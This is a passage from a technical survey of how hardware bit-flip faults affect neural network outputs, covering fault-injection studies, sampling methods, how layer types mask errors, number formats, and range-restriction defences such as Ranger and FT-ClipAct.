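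Even 1.3% is high for particle strikes if a system keeps its weights in memory for a long time, because the flips accumulate. At LeNet's rate, 47 random flips would give a 50% chance of at least one harmful flip.

These figures leave out flips that spoil only a few images. To find some, Hong and colleagues picked one image from each class and looked for flips that changed its label to a particular wrong class while reducing the relative accuracy by less than 0.05. Such flips were less common than the very damaging ones but still numerous. In the CIFAR-10 AlexNet, a flip in any of about 8,000 parameters could change the label of one class's chosen image to one particular wrong class. Someone who checked only the overall accuracy would probably miss such flips.

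### Flipping values during the calculation

Li and colleagues injected faults into the numbers that pass through an accelerator's arithmetic units. They had no circuit designs for the accelerators, so they modified Tiny-CNN, a C++ program that runs a network, and matched each line of its code to a piece of hardware. They could then simulate a fault in a latch by flipping a bit in the corresponding variable.

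The four networks were AlexNet, CaffeNet, NiN and ConvNet. The first three classify ImageNet pictures, and ConvNet is a five-layer network for CIFAR-10. CaffeNet is a close relative of AlexNet, and NiN has 12 convolutional layers and no fully connected ones.

In the floating-point formats, only flips in the high exponent bits were likely to change the answer. In the fixed-point formats, the vulnerable bits were all in the integer part. Flips from 0 to 1 in the high exponent bits were more likely to change the answer than flips from 1 to 0, but the difference was less stark than for weights, where flips from 1 to 0 never did serious damage. The size of the values may explain this. In AlexNet's first layer, fault-free values run from about −692 to 663, so a flip from 1 to 0 that shrinks one almost to zero can change a sum by hundreds, while shrinking a weight of 0.2 almost to zero changes very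 little.

The same study also compared corrupted activations with each layer's normal range, which runs from the smallest to the largest value in fault-free runs. In AlexNet with 16-bit floats, 80% of the corrupted values that changed the answer lay outside this range, compared with 9.67% of those that didn't change it.

An out-of-range value still probably won't change the answer, because harmful faults are so rare. In this network and format, only 0.32% of faults changed the answer. If the two percentages hold for all faults, 100,000 faults would produce about 256 harmful values outside the range and about 9,640 harmless ones, so only about 2.6% of the out-of-range values would do harm. Li and colleagues also write that more than 80% of the errors with a large deviation changed the answer, but this seems to reverse the percentage, which should be the share of answer-changing errors that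 had a large deviation. A range check should catch most of the harmful errors, along with many harmless ones.

Most top-exponent flips are harmless here. In AlexNet with 32-bit floats, a random fault changed the answer 0.38% of the time. Even if the top exponent bit caused every one of those changes, only about 12% of its flips (32 times 0.38%) would have changed the answer, whereas 47% of top-exponent flips in AlexNet's weights caused a serious loss of accuracy. The two measures differ, but a gap is also expected because a latch fault reaches only one output, many activations are zero, and ReLU and pooling remove many of the remaining errors.

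When a fault changed the top class in the ImageNet networks, the new one usually came from outside the original top five. This suggests that harmful errors disrupt the whole ranking more often than they reverse a close decision. In ConvNet, the most vulnerable of the four networks, the new top class was usually one of the original top five. ConvNet has only ten classes and few layers, and Li and colleagues suggest that even a small disturbance can change its ranking.

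### Rates across several studies

In their 2025 retrospective, Li and colleagues collected estimates of the chance that one fault reaches the output. A flip-flop is a circuit that holds one bit, and SRAM is fast on-chip memory.

| Network and task | Number format | Place of the fault | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| NiN, ImageNet | 32-bit / 16-bit float | Flip-flops and SRAM | 1.62% / 0.28% |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 32-bit / 16-bit float | Flip-flops and SRAM | 0.38% / 0.32% |
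| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 32-bit fixed point | Neuron output | 0.32% |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 32-bit fixed point | Neuron output | 1.04% |
| VGG11, traffic signs | 32-bit fixed point | Neuron output | 0.10% |
| DAVE / Comma.ai, steering | 32-bit fixed point | Neuron output | 0.12% / 0.09% |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 8-bit integer | Neuron output | 0.80% |
| ShuffleNet / SqueezeNet, ImageNet | 8-bit integer | Neuron output | 0.70% / 0.35% |
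| GoogleNet / ResNet50, ImageNet | 8-bit integer | Neuron output | 0.30% / 0.25% |
| VGG19, ImageNet | 8-bit integer | Neuron output | 0.15% |

Most of the rates are below 0.5%. They can't be used to rank the networks, because the format and fault location change from row to row. The steering networks also produce an angle instead of a class, so someone has to decide how large an error counts as a failure.

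The 8-bit rows leave out biases and accumulators, which quantised networks usually keep in 32 bits. *Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training* (2025) reports that, at the same fault rate, flips in these 32-bit numbers reduced accuracy more than flips in the 8-bit ones. Their normal values leave many of the top bits unused, so a flip there produces a number far outside the usual range. Flipping the top exponent bit of a small float has the same effect.

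### The same bit in different values

Bires and colleagues tested directly how much the original value matters. They used ResNet8, a CIFAR-10 classifier small enough for them to run every single-bit fault in its activations, 9,437,184 in all, using 5,000 images.

In one representative layer, the effect of a bit flip on the network's accuracy depended on the activation's value before the flip. This was true for both bit 30, the top exponent bit, and bit 27, with 65,536 injections each. Flipping the same bit had little or no effect on accuracy for some ranges of values and reduced it steeply for others.

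This is what the floating-point format predicts, as three ordinary activations show:

| Activation | After flipping bit 30 | After flipping bit 27 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | Almost 0 |
| 0.9 | $3.1 \times 10^{38}$ | 0.000014 |
| 2.1 | Almost 0 | 137,626 |

The dangerous bit is bit 30 for an activation of 0.9 and bit 27 for an activation of 2.1. A chart of only the average damage at each bit position hides this difference, because the average depends on how many activations are above or below 2. Two layers of the same network could therefore have different dangerous bits. Bires and colleagues saw the same dependence on value in weights, but weights vary less, and nearly all are below 2.

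### Choosing which faults to inject

ResNet8 is unusually small. Most networks require a sample, and a poor one can give a misleading answer.

*Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections* (Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues, 2023) provides a complete set of results for checking estimates made from samples. The team forced every bit of every weight in two CIFAR-10 networks, ResNet-20 and MobileNetV2, first to 0 and then to 1. One of these settings matches the bit's existing value and changes nothing, while the other is the same as a flip. Testing the 17 million faults in ResNet-20 took about 37 days, and testing the 141 million in MobileNetV2 took about 54.

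The usual formula for the size of a sample is

$$n = \frac{N}{1 + e^2\,\dfrac{N-1}{t^2\,p(1-p)}}$$

where $N$ is the number of possible faults, $e$ the margin of error, $p$ the expected share of harmful faults and $t$ a constant set by the confidence level (2.58 for 99%). If nobody knows $p$, the safe choice is 0.5, which gives the largest sample. For ResNet-20 and a margin of one percentage point, the formula gives 16,625 faults, or about 0.1% of the total.

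The sample of 16,625 faults is enough to estimate the failure rate of the whole network, but not to compare its parts. Only 27 of the faults fall in the first layer, fewer than one per bit position. When Ruospo and colleagues used this sample to estimate the rate in each layer, the average margin of error was 1.57 points for ResNet-20 and 3.28 for MobileNetV2, well above the one point they aimed for.

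They solved this by drawing a separate sample for each bit position in each layer. With $p$ fixed at 0.5, this requires 4.9 million injections in ResNet-20, more than a quarter of all possible faults. They reduced the number by estimating $p$ from the weights. If flipping a bit hardly changes the weights, it will rarely do harm, so a few tests are enough. The final sample had 207,837 faults, or 1.21% of the total, and an average margin of 0.08 points. For MobileNetV2, a sample of 0.55% of the faults was enough.

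*A Fast Reliability Analysis of Image Segmentation Neural Networks* (Gavarini, Ruospo and Sanchez, 2023) compares ways of choosing which faults to inject into U-Net, a network that labels every pixel of an image. A purely random campaign and a badly designed statistical one both missed some of the network's critical features, while a well-designed sample of only 0.07% of the faults measured the vulnerability of each layer and bit to within one point.

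Stratified sampling divides the faults into groups and samples each group separately, which can reduce the number of flips needed. Suppose that flipping a certain bit never changes the answer in 90% of the activations and changes it half of the time in the other 10%. The true failure rate is then 5%. In a random sample of 1,000 flips, about 900 land on activations where they have no effect, and the estimate has a typical error of 0.69 percentage points. A researcher who knows the two groups in advance can get the same precision with 53 flips in the risky group. The estimate is the fraction of those flips that change the answer, about half, multiplied by 10%, the group's share of all the activations.

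In practice nobody knows in advance which group is safe. TreeFI, the method of Bires and colleagues, uses its ranges of stored values as the groups, with no more than about 15 for each layer and bit position. Each group $k$ receives a risk score $r_k$ between 0 and 1, based on how far a flip moves its values, and a number of injections proportional to

$$W_k\sqrt{r_k(1-r_k)}$$

where $W_k$ is the share of values that fall in the group. Common groups therefore receive more injections, and so do those whose outcome is hard to predict. The risk scores only decide where to inject. The failure rate comes from the injections themselves, weighted by $W_k$.

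TreeFI needed 34,934 injections and 28 minutes to estimate the vulnerability of ResNet8's activations within a one-point margin of error at 99% confidence. A data-aware method of the kind that Ruospo and colleagues proposed needed 740,354 injections and over seven hours to meet the same target. Bires and colleagues checked the estimates against the complete results. TreeFI identified the same most vulnerable bits and layers, and its errors stayed within the target. The reduction was smaller for weights, from 753,050 injections to 79,426, because there is less variation in their values for TreeFI to exploit.

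The risk score can also be misleading. Bires and colleagues tried 88 settings for it, and 28 missed the target. The worst settings separated safe values from risky ones very sharply, which left too few injections to correct a wrong guess.

A margin of error of one percentage point is suitable for estimating how often flips in a single dangerous bit do harm, because that rate may be high. It is too wide for the failure rate of a whole network, which is often near 1%. In *An Effective Iterative Statistical Fault Injection Methodology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ruospo, Sonza Reorda and colleagues give the example of a 0.16% estimate with a margin of five points, which means only that the true rate is between 0 and 5.16%.

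Narrower margins require far more injections, but a low failure rate reduces the number. For a margin of 0.1 points with 99% confidence in a very large network, the formula gives about 1.66 million injections if the failure rate $p$ is 0.5 and about 85,000 if it is 1.3%. To use this, the iterative method starts with a small sample, calculates the failure rate and the margin, and adds injections until the margin is small enough. At a margin of 0.01 points, it needed about 66% fewer faults than the one-step formula for ResNet-20 and 90% fewer for MobileNetV2.

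### Finding the harmful bits

To protect the dangerous bits, an engineer has to know which they are, and even an accurate failure rate doesn't identify them. *BinFI* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) presents a search for these bits. It relies on most operations in a network being monotonic, or nearly so, meaning that a larger input error produces a larger output error. So if flipping one bit from 0 to 1 changes the answer, flipping a higher bit from 0 to 1 in the same number should too.

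The program takes one number, lists the bits that are 0 and flips the middle one. If the network's answer changes, it tries a lower bit next; otherwise it tries a higher one. After a few steps it has found the lowest harmful bit, and it counts all the 0s above that bit as harmful too, without testing each one. It then does the same for the bits that are 1. This takes about a fifth as many tests as flipping every bit.

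Chen and colleagues checked the search's results against exhaustive tests on ten images per network. In the four driving-related networks, the search found 99.56% of the harmful bits on average, and 99.63% of the bits it marked as harmful were harmful. With the same number of tests, random injection found about 19% of the harmful bits. Even with as many tests as there were bits, it found only about 63%, because it hit some bits several times and others never. However, random injection estimated the overall failure rate nearly as accurately as the search, with fewer tests. The search works badly where its assumption fails. In AlexNet with local response normalisation, where a larger input can give a smaller output, almost a quarter of the bits it marked as harmful were harmless.

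These exhaustive tests produced much higher failure rates than the 2025 retrospective lists. In VGG11 with traffic signs, 18% of the bits were harmful, compared with 0.10% in the retrospective, and in VGG16 9.1% were, compared with 1.04%. Chen and colleagues used 32-bit fixed-point numbers with 21 integer bits, most of which represent values far larger than the network needs. The retrospective does not give the position of the binary point for its rows, which can greatly change the failure rate. In AlexNet, Li and colleagues found a rate of 7.19% with 21 integer bits and about 0.03% with five. Chen and colleagues also tested only some of the operations in these two networks, and in VGG16 only the first 100 values of each. The gap may have other causes too, but a failure rate for "32-bit fixed point" is hard to interpret without knowing where the binary point is.

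### One clean flip at a time

Each of these experiments flips a single bit in one number that the program can access. Bires and colleagues note that real faults may change several bits at once or affect related locations. They chose single flips to compare sampling methods, not to imitate hardware. Chen and colleagues defend single flips by citing studies of other programs, in which flipping several bits caused wrong outputs about as often as flipping one. Those studies are better evidence about several wrong bits in one value than about a fault that corrupts a whole block of outputs.

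Li and colleagues left out the control circuits, the logic between the latches, the main memory and the connections to it. Chen and colleagues assumed that error-correcting codes protect the memory, while Hong and colleagues assumed that it is unprotected. A fault in a control circuit might make the chip write a correct number to the wrong address, which flipping a bit in a weight or an activation cannot reproduce.

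Software injection also leaves out how often faults occur in each component. To get a component's failure rate, Li and colleagues multiply the chance that a fault changes the network's answer by the number of bits in the component and the fault rate per bit.

The rate of faults can greatly affect how likely an attack is to succeed. Hong and colleagues simulated Rowhammer attacks on VGG16 by an attacker who cannot choose which bits to flip, using a database of the flips that hammering had caused in 12 real memory set-ups. For each set-up they made 25 runs of up to 300 hammering attempts. With the most susceptible memory, which had 21,538 recorded flips from 0 to 1, the attack seriously damaged the network in 24 of the 25 runs. With the least susceptible, which had 1,365, it succeeded in one run and used all 300 attempts without success in the other 24. In the successful run, a single flip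 reduced the network's relative accuracy by 99.9%.

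## What activation functions, pooling and normalisation do to an error

Flipping the top exponent bit does serious damage in about half of a typical network's weights and very little in the other half. The flip changes the weight enormously in both cases, so the difference must come from the layers the error passes through before the logits. Those layers may remove the error, shrink it, pass it on unchanged or enlarge it, depending on its sign and size.

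### ReLU and the sign of an error

ReLU passes on a huge positive error in full, but a negative error can lower the neuron's output only to zero, so positive weights should be more vulnerable. To check this, Hong and colleagues counted the vulnerable parameters of each sign in every layer of LeNet. Positive parameters were more vulnerable overall, but negative ones were also vulnerable in the first and last layers.

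The last layer has no ReLU after it, so a hugely negative weight there gives its class a hugely negative logit, and the network stops predicting that class. With ten classes, the network loses about a tenth of its correct answers, which is right at the threshold for serious damage. With 1,000 classes, it would lose about 0.1%, and the weight would not count as vulnerable.

Hong and colleagues suggest that corrupting a weight in the first layer is much like corrupting the image itself. There are two other possible reasons. Programs often shift pixel values so that their average is zero, which makes dark pixels negative, and multiplying a negative pixel by a huge negative weight gives a huge positive number. LeNet's first layer also has only six channels, so zeroing one removes a sixth of what the later layers receive.

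Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe (2024), in *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation*, flipped bits in a U-Net with 31 million parameters that assigns each pixel of a road scene to one of six classes. Its last layer has one bias per class, three positive and three negative, all smaller than 1 in magnitude. Flipping the top exponent bit of a positive bias should make the network assign every pixel to that class, and flipping it in a negative bias should remove that class from the output. From the share of pixels in each class, they calculated that these flips would change 37.29% of the pixels on average. They measured 34%.

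The hidden layers of the same network differ in how many of their biases are positive, from 6 of 64 in one early layer to 30 of 32 in the last hidden layer. Layers with a larger share of positive biases tended to have higher error rates from top-exponent flips. There were exceptions, partly because a corrupted negative bias can still cause errors by turning off a useful channel.

Hong and colleagues found 50.2% of the parameters vulnerable in their basic MNIST network, but 99.2% in a version that differed only in using PReLU instead of ReLU. PReLU multiplies negative inputs by a learned slope instead of replacing them with zero. With a slope of 0.25, a sum of $-10^{37}$ becomes $-2.5 \times 10^{36}$, which is still enormous. This is strong evidence that ReLU was protecting nearly all of the remaining 49.8% of parameters in the basic network.

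ReLU protects only against errors that arise before it is applied. Beyer, Morozov and colleagues (2020), in *Fault Injectors for TensorFlow*, flipped bits in the results of individual operations in a traffic-sign network that uses PReLU. The software computes PReLU in two branches, one for positive and one for negative inputs, then adds the results. Errors in additions reduced accuracy more than errors in multiplications, although the network has fewer additions. Beyer and colleagues think this is because the addition in PReLU comes last, so its errors go straight to the next layer, while an error in the subtraction at the start of the negative branch is first scaled down by two multiplications.

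A fault can also occur in the activation function itself. *DeepLaser* (Breier, Hou and colleagues, 2018) used a laser to make a microcontroller skip single instructions while computing an activation function. The successful faults set the output of ReLU to 0, reversed the sign of tanh and turned a sigmoid output of $y$ into $1-y$. The paper then simulated these faults in the last hidden layer of networks trained on MNIST. To cause a misclassification more than half of the time, an attacker had to fault about half of the layer's neurons if they used sigmoid or tanh, and at least three quarters if they used ReLU. Setting a neuron's output to 0 is evidently less harmful than making it huge.

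### What pooling discards

Max pooling forwards one value from each block, so it deletes errors in the other values unless they become the largest. Average pooling lets every error through but divides it by the size of the block. Take a 2-by-2 block containing 3, 1, 0 and 2:

| Fault | Max pooling | Average pooling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1.5 |
| 1 becomes 2.5 | 3 | 1.875 |
| 3 becomes 0 | 2 | 0.75 |
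| 1 becomes 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 250,001 |

Max pooling is better than average pooling at removing small errors. It also limits the harm when an error lowers the largest value in a window, because the second largest takes its place. Neither kind stops a huge positive error. Average pooling over a 2×2 window cuts the error to a quarter, which makes no practical difference when the error is $10^{37}$.

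Averaging helps more when the error is moderate and the block is large. Many networks average each 7-by-7 feature map into one number before the last layer, which divides an error in a single activation by 49. Averaging helps much less when a weight is corrupted, because that disturbs the whole channel. If all 49 values are too high by 10, their average is also too high by 10.

Li and colleagues measured how many errors disappear on the way through AlexNet with 16-bit floats. After injecting a fault, they compared the last layer's activations bit by bit with those of a fault-free run. They report that pooling or ReLU masked 84.36% of the faults on average. Of the faults that reached the last layer, about 5.5% changed the network's answer.

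The 84.36% is approximate. The same paper lists the share of faults that survived from each of the five convolutional layers, from 19.38% for the first to 1.63% for the fifth. These shares average 8.3%, which would mean 91.7% of the faults disappeared. The experiment did not measure pooling and ReLU separately, and other steps may have contributed. In 16-bit arithmetic, for example, rounding can remove a small error when the chip adds it to a much larger number. All four networks in the study use max pooling, so the figure does not apply to average pooling.

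When Beyer and colleagues flipped one random bit in the output of each layer of VGG16 and VGG19, the first max-pooling layers were the most critical. They attribute this to the part these layers play in extracting features. A simpler reason may also be that a max-pooling layer can discard an error in a convolutional layer's output when a neighbouring value is larger, but can't discard an error in its own output.

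### Local response normalisation

Local response normalisation divides each activation by a number that grows with the activations at the same position in neighbouring channels:

$$b_i = \frac{a_i}{\left(k + \alpha \sum_j a_j^2\right)^{\beta}}$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation in channel $i$, and the sum covers that channel and up to two on each side. AlexNet uses $k = 2$, $\alpha = 0.0001$ and $\beta = 0.75$.

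Suppose an activation is 10 and its neighbours are 0, so the formula gives 5.9. If a fault raises the activation to 1,000,000, the bracket grows to about $10^8$. Raising it to the power 0.75 gives $10^6$, so the output is 1, which is smaller than the correct value. With these constants, no activation can produce an output above about 52, and above an input of 200, a larger error gives a smaller output.

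Normalisation also shrinks correct values in neighbouring channels. A correct activation of 10 in the next channel is divided by the same million and becomes 0.00001. One huge error reduces up to five channels to nearly zero at one position, which is much milder than a huge value spreading through the next layer. The protection comes from this division, although Li and colleagues describe the layer as averaging the faulty value with its correct neighbours.

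Their measurements agree with the formula. AlexNet and CaffeNet have this normalisation after each of their first two convolutional layers, and faults in those layers very rarely changed the answer. NiN and ConvNet don't have it, and their convolutional layers were all about equally vulnerable. Li and colleagues also injected faults into the first layer and measured how far the activations were from their correct values after each later layer. The distance fell sharply between the first and second layers of AlexNet and CaffeNet, as the formula predicts, and stayed roughly level in the other two networks. Comparing different networks gives weaker evidence than removing the normalisation from AlexNet would.

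### Batch normalisation and dropout

Batch normalisation does not have this effect. It divides by a standard deviation that is fixed after training, so a huge activation cannot increase the divisor. With a standard deviation of 0.5 and $\gamma = 1$, an error of 1,000,000 becomes 2,000,000. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues found that batch normalisation in the U-Net always widened the range of the values passing through it.

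Hong and colleagues expected batch normalisation and dropout to help for another reason. Both tend to keep the weights small. They trained versions of three networks with dropout alone and with both techniques, and measured the share of vulnerable parameters:

| Network | Neither | Dropout | Dropout and batch normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic MNIST | 50.2% | 49.4% | 51.0% |
| LeNet | 46.8% | 45.1% | 49.0% |
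| Basic CIFAR-10 | 46.8% | 40.5% | 46.0% |

Smaller weights gave little protection. This is expected, since flipping the top exponent bit of a weight of 0.01 still gives $3.4 \times 10^{36}$. Dropout reduced the share in all three networks, by at most 6.3 percentage points, and adding batch normalisation raised it again each time. Some of these differences may be chance variation between training runs.

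Dropout cannot mask an error while the network is in use, because it switches neurons off only during training. Beyer and colleagues confirmed that injecting a fault after a dropout layer had the same effect as injecting it after the preceding layer.

Batch normalisation also adds parameters, some much more sensitive to faults than others. The most sensitive parameter in the U-Net was $\gamma$, which multiplies a whole channel. Its values were mostly between 0.1 and 2. Those between 1 and 2 become NaN when the top exponent bit flips, and the NaN spreads until the whole output is wrong. Those below 1 become huge, and dividing by a small standard deviation can then push the result to infinity. In a pruned version of the network, one layer had some $\gamma$ values between 2 and 3. In that layer, flips in the top exponent bit did less harm and flips in bits 26 to 29 did more, as expected for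 numbers above 2.

The stored mean and variance seem much safer. Hong and colleagues found that corrupting either one in InceptionV3 caused negligible damage. A huge variance shrinks the normalised values to almost nothing, leaving only $\beta$. A huge positive mean makes the channel negative, and ReLU then sets it to zero. But a huge negative mean should produce large positive activations, which are dangerous, so the arithmetic does not fully explain this result.

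Engineers often merge batch normalisation into the preceding convolution before they deploy a network, a step called folding. The new weights and bias are

$$\hat{w} = \frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\,w \qquad \hat{b} = \frac{\gamma\,(b-\mu)}{\sigma} + \beta$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. Since $\gamma$ no longer exists as a separate number, a fault cannot corrupt it. In the U-Net, folding eliminated the layers with the highest error rates and made the convolution weights less sensitive. The biases became more sensitive because folding made them larger, which gave some of them several dangerous bits. In the first layer, all 32 biases were between −1 and 1 before folding, but only 15 were afterwards.

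### Skip connections

A skip connection carries values past one or more layers and delivers them further on. In ResNet, it adds a block's input to its output:

$$y = x + F(x)$$

If $x$ contains an error $\delta$, then $y$ contains it too, even if the layers inside $F$ mask it completely. The connection also helps when a fault sets the output of $F$ to zero, because it still passes the correct $x$ to $y$.

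A U-Net shrinks the image in its encoder layers and enlarges it again in its decoder layers, with skip connections from encoder to decoder. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues found that faults in encoder weights did more damage than faults in decoder weights. They attribute this to the skip connections, which give early errors a short route to the output, and to the many batch normalisation layers on the longer route. They did not test the network without skip connections, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

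Skip connections seem to have little effect on how vulnerable an image classifier's weights are. In the ImageNet tests of Hong and colleagues, 47.8% of the sampled parameters were vulnerable in ResNet50 and 49.0% in DenseNet161, which both have skip connections. In AlexNet and VGG16, which have none, 47.3% and 42.1% were vulnerable. The four networks differ in many other ways, which could hide a modest effect in either direction.

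### Testing whether size is what matters

The effects of ReLU, pooling and local response normalisation suggest that an error has to be large and positive to do much harm. Range restriction can test whether size matters, because it limits activations to their normal range, which shrinks corrupted values without correcting them. If their size causes the damage, most of the damage should disappear.

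Li and colleagues began with a detector, which reports errors without correcting them. They widened each layer's normal range by 10% and flagged any value outside it. In 180,000 fault injections into AlexNet, CaffeNet and NiN, the detector caught 92.5% of the faults that changed the answer. They left out ConvNet and the two narrow fixed-point formats, in which harmful errors often stay within the normal range.

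They also report a precision of 90.21%, but they define precision unusually, as one minus the fraction of injected faults that were harmless but flagged. About 9.8% of all injected faults therefore caused a false alarm. Because harmful faults are so rare, a system that repeated its calculation after every alarm would usually do so unnecessarily.

The detector worked better with number formats in which flipped bits cause larger errors. Li and colleagues calculated that, on a research accelerator called Eyeriss, the detector would reduce the rate of wrong answers by 96% with 32-bit floats and by 70% with 16-bit floats.

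Clipping the values avoids repeating any computation. *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (Chen, Li and Pattabiraman, 2020) describes Ranger, a program that adds limits to an existing network. Ranger finds the largest value each activation function produces over a fifth of the training images and reduces anything above that maximum to it. It applies the same limit to any pooling, reshaping or concatenation step that follows.

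Their worked example shows why the later steps need limits too. Suppose the first ReLU has a limit of 10, the next has a limit of 1,000, and a fault in the pooling step between them changes a 2 to 1,026. The next convolution copies this value into every output channel. If only the ReLUs have limits, the second one lets 1,000 through in every channel. If the pooling step also has the first ReLU's limit, the faulty value is cut to 10 before it spreads.

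Chen and colleagues injected single-bit faults into eight networks with 32-bit fixed-point numbers, using ten images for each:

| Network | Wrong outputs without Ranger | With Ranger |
|---|---|---|
| Six image classifiers, average | 14.92% | 0.44% |
| Comma.ai steering | 24.98% | 0.49% |
| Dave steering | 20.42% | 7.35% |

These are reductions by factors of about 34, 50 and 3. Without faults, the limits did not reduce any network's accuracy, and they added about 0.5% to the computation. In VGG16, normal values exceeded the limits in only 5 of 50,000 cases. Dave improved least because it calculates the steering angle with an arctangent, which can turn a small error in its input into a large error in the angle. A version retrained to give the angle in degrees did better.

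How much Ranger helps depends on the number format. The high failure rates without Ranger suggest a format with many unused high bits, and errors from flips in those bits are the easiest to clip. Chen and colleagues also tested a 16-bit fixed-point format, but it used 14 bits for the integer part, so most flips still produced large errors. Ranger reduced the failure rate in that format from 15.11% to 0.93%.

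### Clipping errors from corrupted weights

A corrupted weight is harder to deal with because it can push a whole channel to the limit for every image. Hong and colleagues tried two limits in networks they had already trained. One was ReLU6, which reduces every value above 6 to 6, and the other was each layer's largest normal value.

| Network | Limit | Accuracy without faults | Vulnerable parameters |
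|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | None | 56.52% | 47.3% |
| AlexNet | 6 | 39.80% | 2.8% |
| AlexNet | Layer maximum | 56.52% | 5.3% |
| VGG16 | None | 64.28% | 41.1% |
| VGG16 | 6 | 38.58% | 11.7% |
| VGG16 | Layer maximum | 64.28% | 12.1% |

ReLU6 reduced the share of vulnerable parameters the most, but it also cut AlexNet's accuracy by 30% in relative terms, even without a fault. That is three times the drop that makes a parameter count as vulnerable. Capping activations at the layer maximum gave nearly the same protection without this loss. AlexNet lost accuracy because ReLU6 was added after training, and the network's activations often exceed 6. When Hong and colleagues trained the basic MNIST network with ReLU6 from the start, it stayed accurate and only 1.4% of its parameters were vulnerable. With tanh, whose output always lies between −1 and 1, the share was 2.3%.

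In *FT-ClipAct*, Hoang, Hanif and Shafique (2019) set any activation above a limit to zero instead of reducing it to the limit, because a neuron that wrongly outputs zero does less harm than one that outputs a huge value. To choose each layer's limit, they injected faults and searched for the value that gave the best accuracy over a range of fault rates. The best limit was always below the largest normal activation, so the extra protection outweighed the loss of a few genuine activations.

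The tests used AlexNet with CIFAR-10 images and flipped many weight bits at once. When each bit had a 5 in 10 million chance of flipping, average accuracy was 69.36% with clipping and 51.16% without it, compared with 72.8% without faults. Clipping improved the worst runs even more. At a rate of 5 in 100 million, the worst run without clipping had an accuracy of 13.66%, while the worst run with clipping stayed close to 72.8%.

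*FitAct* (2021) gives every neuron its own limit and compares this with the two earlier methods, Ranger and FT-ClipAct, on VGG16 with CIFAR-10 images. Ranger stopped being effective at fault rates above 1 in 10 million, and FT-ClipAct's accuracy fell significantly above 1 in a million. With separate limits, accuracy remained acceptable at 1 in 100,000. These rates correspond to about 47, 470 and 4,700 flipped bits in a VGG16 with 32-bit weights that is the same size as the one Hong and colleagues used for CIFAR-10.

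The ranking of the methods fits the idea that the size of an error matters. A single limit for a whole layer has to allow for its most active neuron, so a fault could still raise another neuron's output from its usual 0.5 to 50 without exceeding the limit. But the comparison puts Ranger at a disadvantage, because it was designed for one temporary fault per run and memory protected by error-correcting codes.

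### Just as many errors, but fewer wrong answers

Cavagnero, dos Santos and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of an error's size most directly, in *Fault-Aware Design and Training to Enhance DNNs Reliability with Zero-Overhead*. They trained a ResNet44 with ReLU6, then also injected faults during training, and then moved ReLU6 ahead of batch normalisation, which normally comes first. Their fault patterns, in which one fault corrupts many outputs of a convolution, were based on radiation tests and circuit simulations.

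The original network lost more than 15 percentage points of accuracy under these faults. ReLU6 recovered about 8 points on CIFAR-10 and 3 on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. Injecting faults during training helped little more until the team reordered the layers so that clipping came before batch normalisation, which brought the total gain to about 12 and 9 points respectively. The team believed that huge injected errors had distorted the averages that batch normalisation learns, and that clipping first prevented this. They did not test the new order without fault training, so its separate effect is unknown.

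They then injected faults into individual GPU instructions. The original and final networks had about the same number of silent data corruptions, but far fewer were critical in the final network. With single-bit flips, wrong predictions almost disappeared. When a fault gave random values to a whole group of GPU threads, wrong predictions became more than ten times rarer on CIFAR-10 and 3.2 times rarer on CIFAR-100. The improvement can't come from masking more errors, because errors still reached the output about as often as before, but they had become too small to change the predicted class.

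### Errors that survive range restriction

Clipping does little to protect the last layer. If the logits normally go up to 15, a corrupted logit of 15 is within the range and can still exceed the correct class's logit. Chen and colleagues confirmed that clipping doesn't help in the last fully connected layer and left that layer out of their tests. They suggest computing it twice instead, which adds little computation because the layer accounts for only 0.0047% of the values in VGG16.

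Clipping still leaves some stored weights vulnerable. In AlexNet, the last layer holds 6.7% of the parameters, which could account for all those that remained vulnerable. In VGG16, the last layer holds only 3.0%, but 12.1% of the parameters remained vulnerable, so at least three quarters of the vulnerable parameters must be in earlier layers. This is probably because a corrupted weight can still hold a neuron or a whole channel at its limit.

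An activation function that limits values can't remove an error that arises in a later step, such as pooling. Chen and colleagues replaced ReLU with tanh, as Hong and colleagues had proposed, and compared the result with Ranger, which also limits values in many of those later steps. In the steering networks, between 4.76% and 9.48% of faults still caused an error of more than 120 degrees with tanh, compared with at most 0.27% with Ranger.

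Whether a limit removes NaN depends on how it is implemented. Common functions for taking the smaller of two numbers return NaN if either number is NaN, so a limit built this way lets it through. The rule in *FT-ClipAct* keeps a value only if it lies between zero and the limit, and otherwise outputs zero. Taken literally, this rule would also remove NaN, because any comparison with NaN is false. Chen and colleagues used fixed-point numbers, which have no NaN, so their results don't show whether a limit would remove it.

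Clipping does not remove errors that stay within the normal range. These errors matter most in small networks such as ConvNet, where a slight disturbance can change the ranking of the classes, and in 8-bit networks, where clipping has little to remove because the number format already keeps most corrupted values within the range.

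## How the number format changes the damage

A bit flip can only produce a value that the number format can store, so the format limits how large the corrupted value can be. For a 32-bit float, that limit is about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$, which is too high to protect the network, while an 8-bit integer must stay between −128 and 127. Several groups tested how much this matters by keeping the same networks and changing only the number format.

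### Spare range in fixed-point numbers

Li and colleagues ran their four networks in six formats. Two of these are 32-bit fixed-point formats that differ only in the position of the binary point. Bit 30, the highest bit below the sign, is worth 1,048,576 in the format with 21 integer bits and 16 in the format with five. In CaffeNet, flipping that bit changed the answer in 26.65% of cases in the first format and 0.22% in the second.

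The narrow format acts as built-in range restriction, because it replaces any result outside about −32 to 32 with the nearest value it can hold. But it also clips correct values, since CaffeNet's fault-free values go beyond this range in six of its eight layers and reach −869 in the first. Li and colleagues measured errors against a fault-free run, so any accuracy the network lost through this clipping would not count as a failure.

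The failure rates that they calculated for the arithmetic units, in failures per billion hours of operation, also depend on how many latches each format needs:

| Format | ConvNet | AlexNet | CaffeNet | NiN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit float | 1.76 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 16-bit float | 0.91 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.008 |
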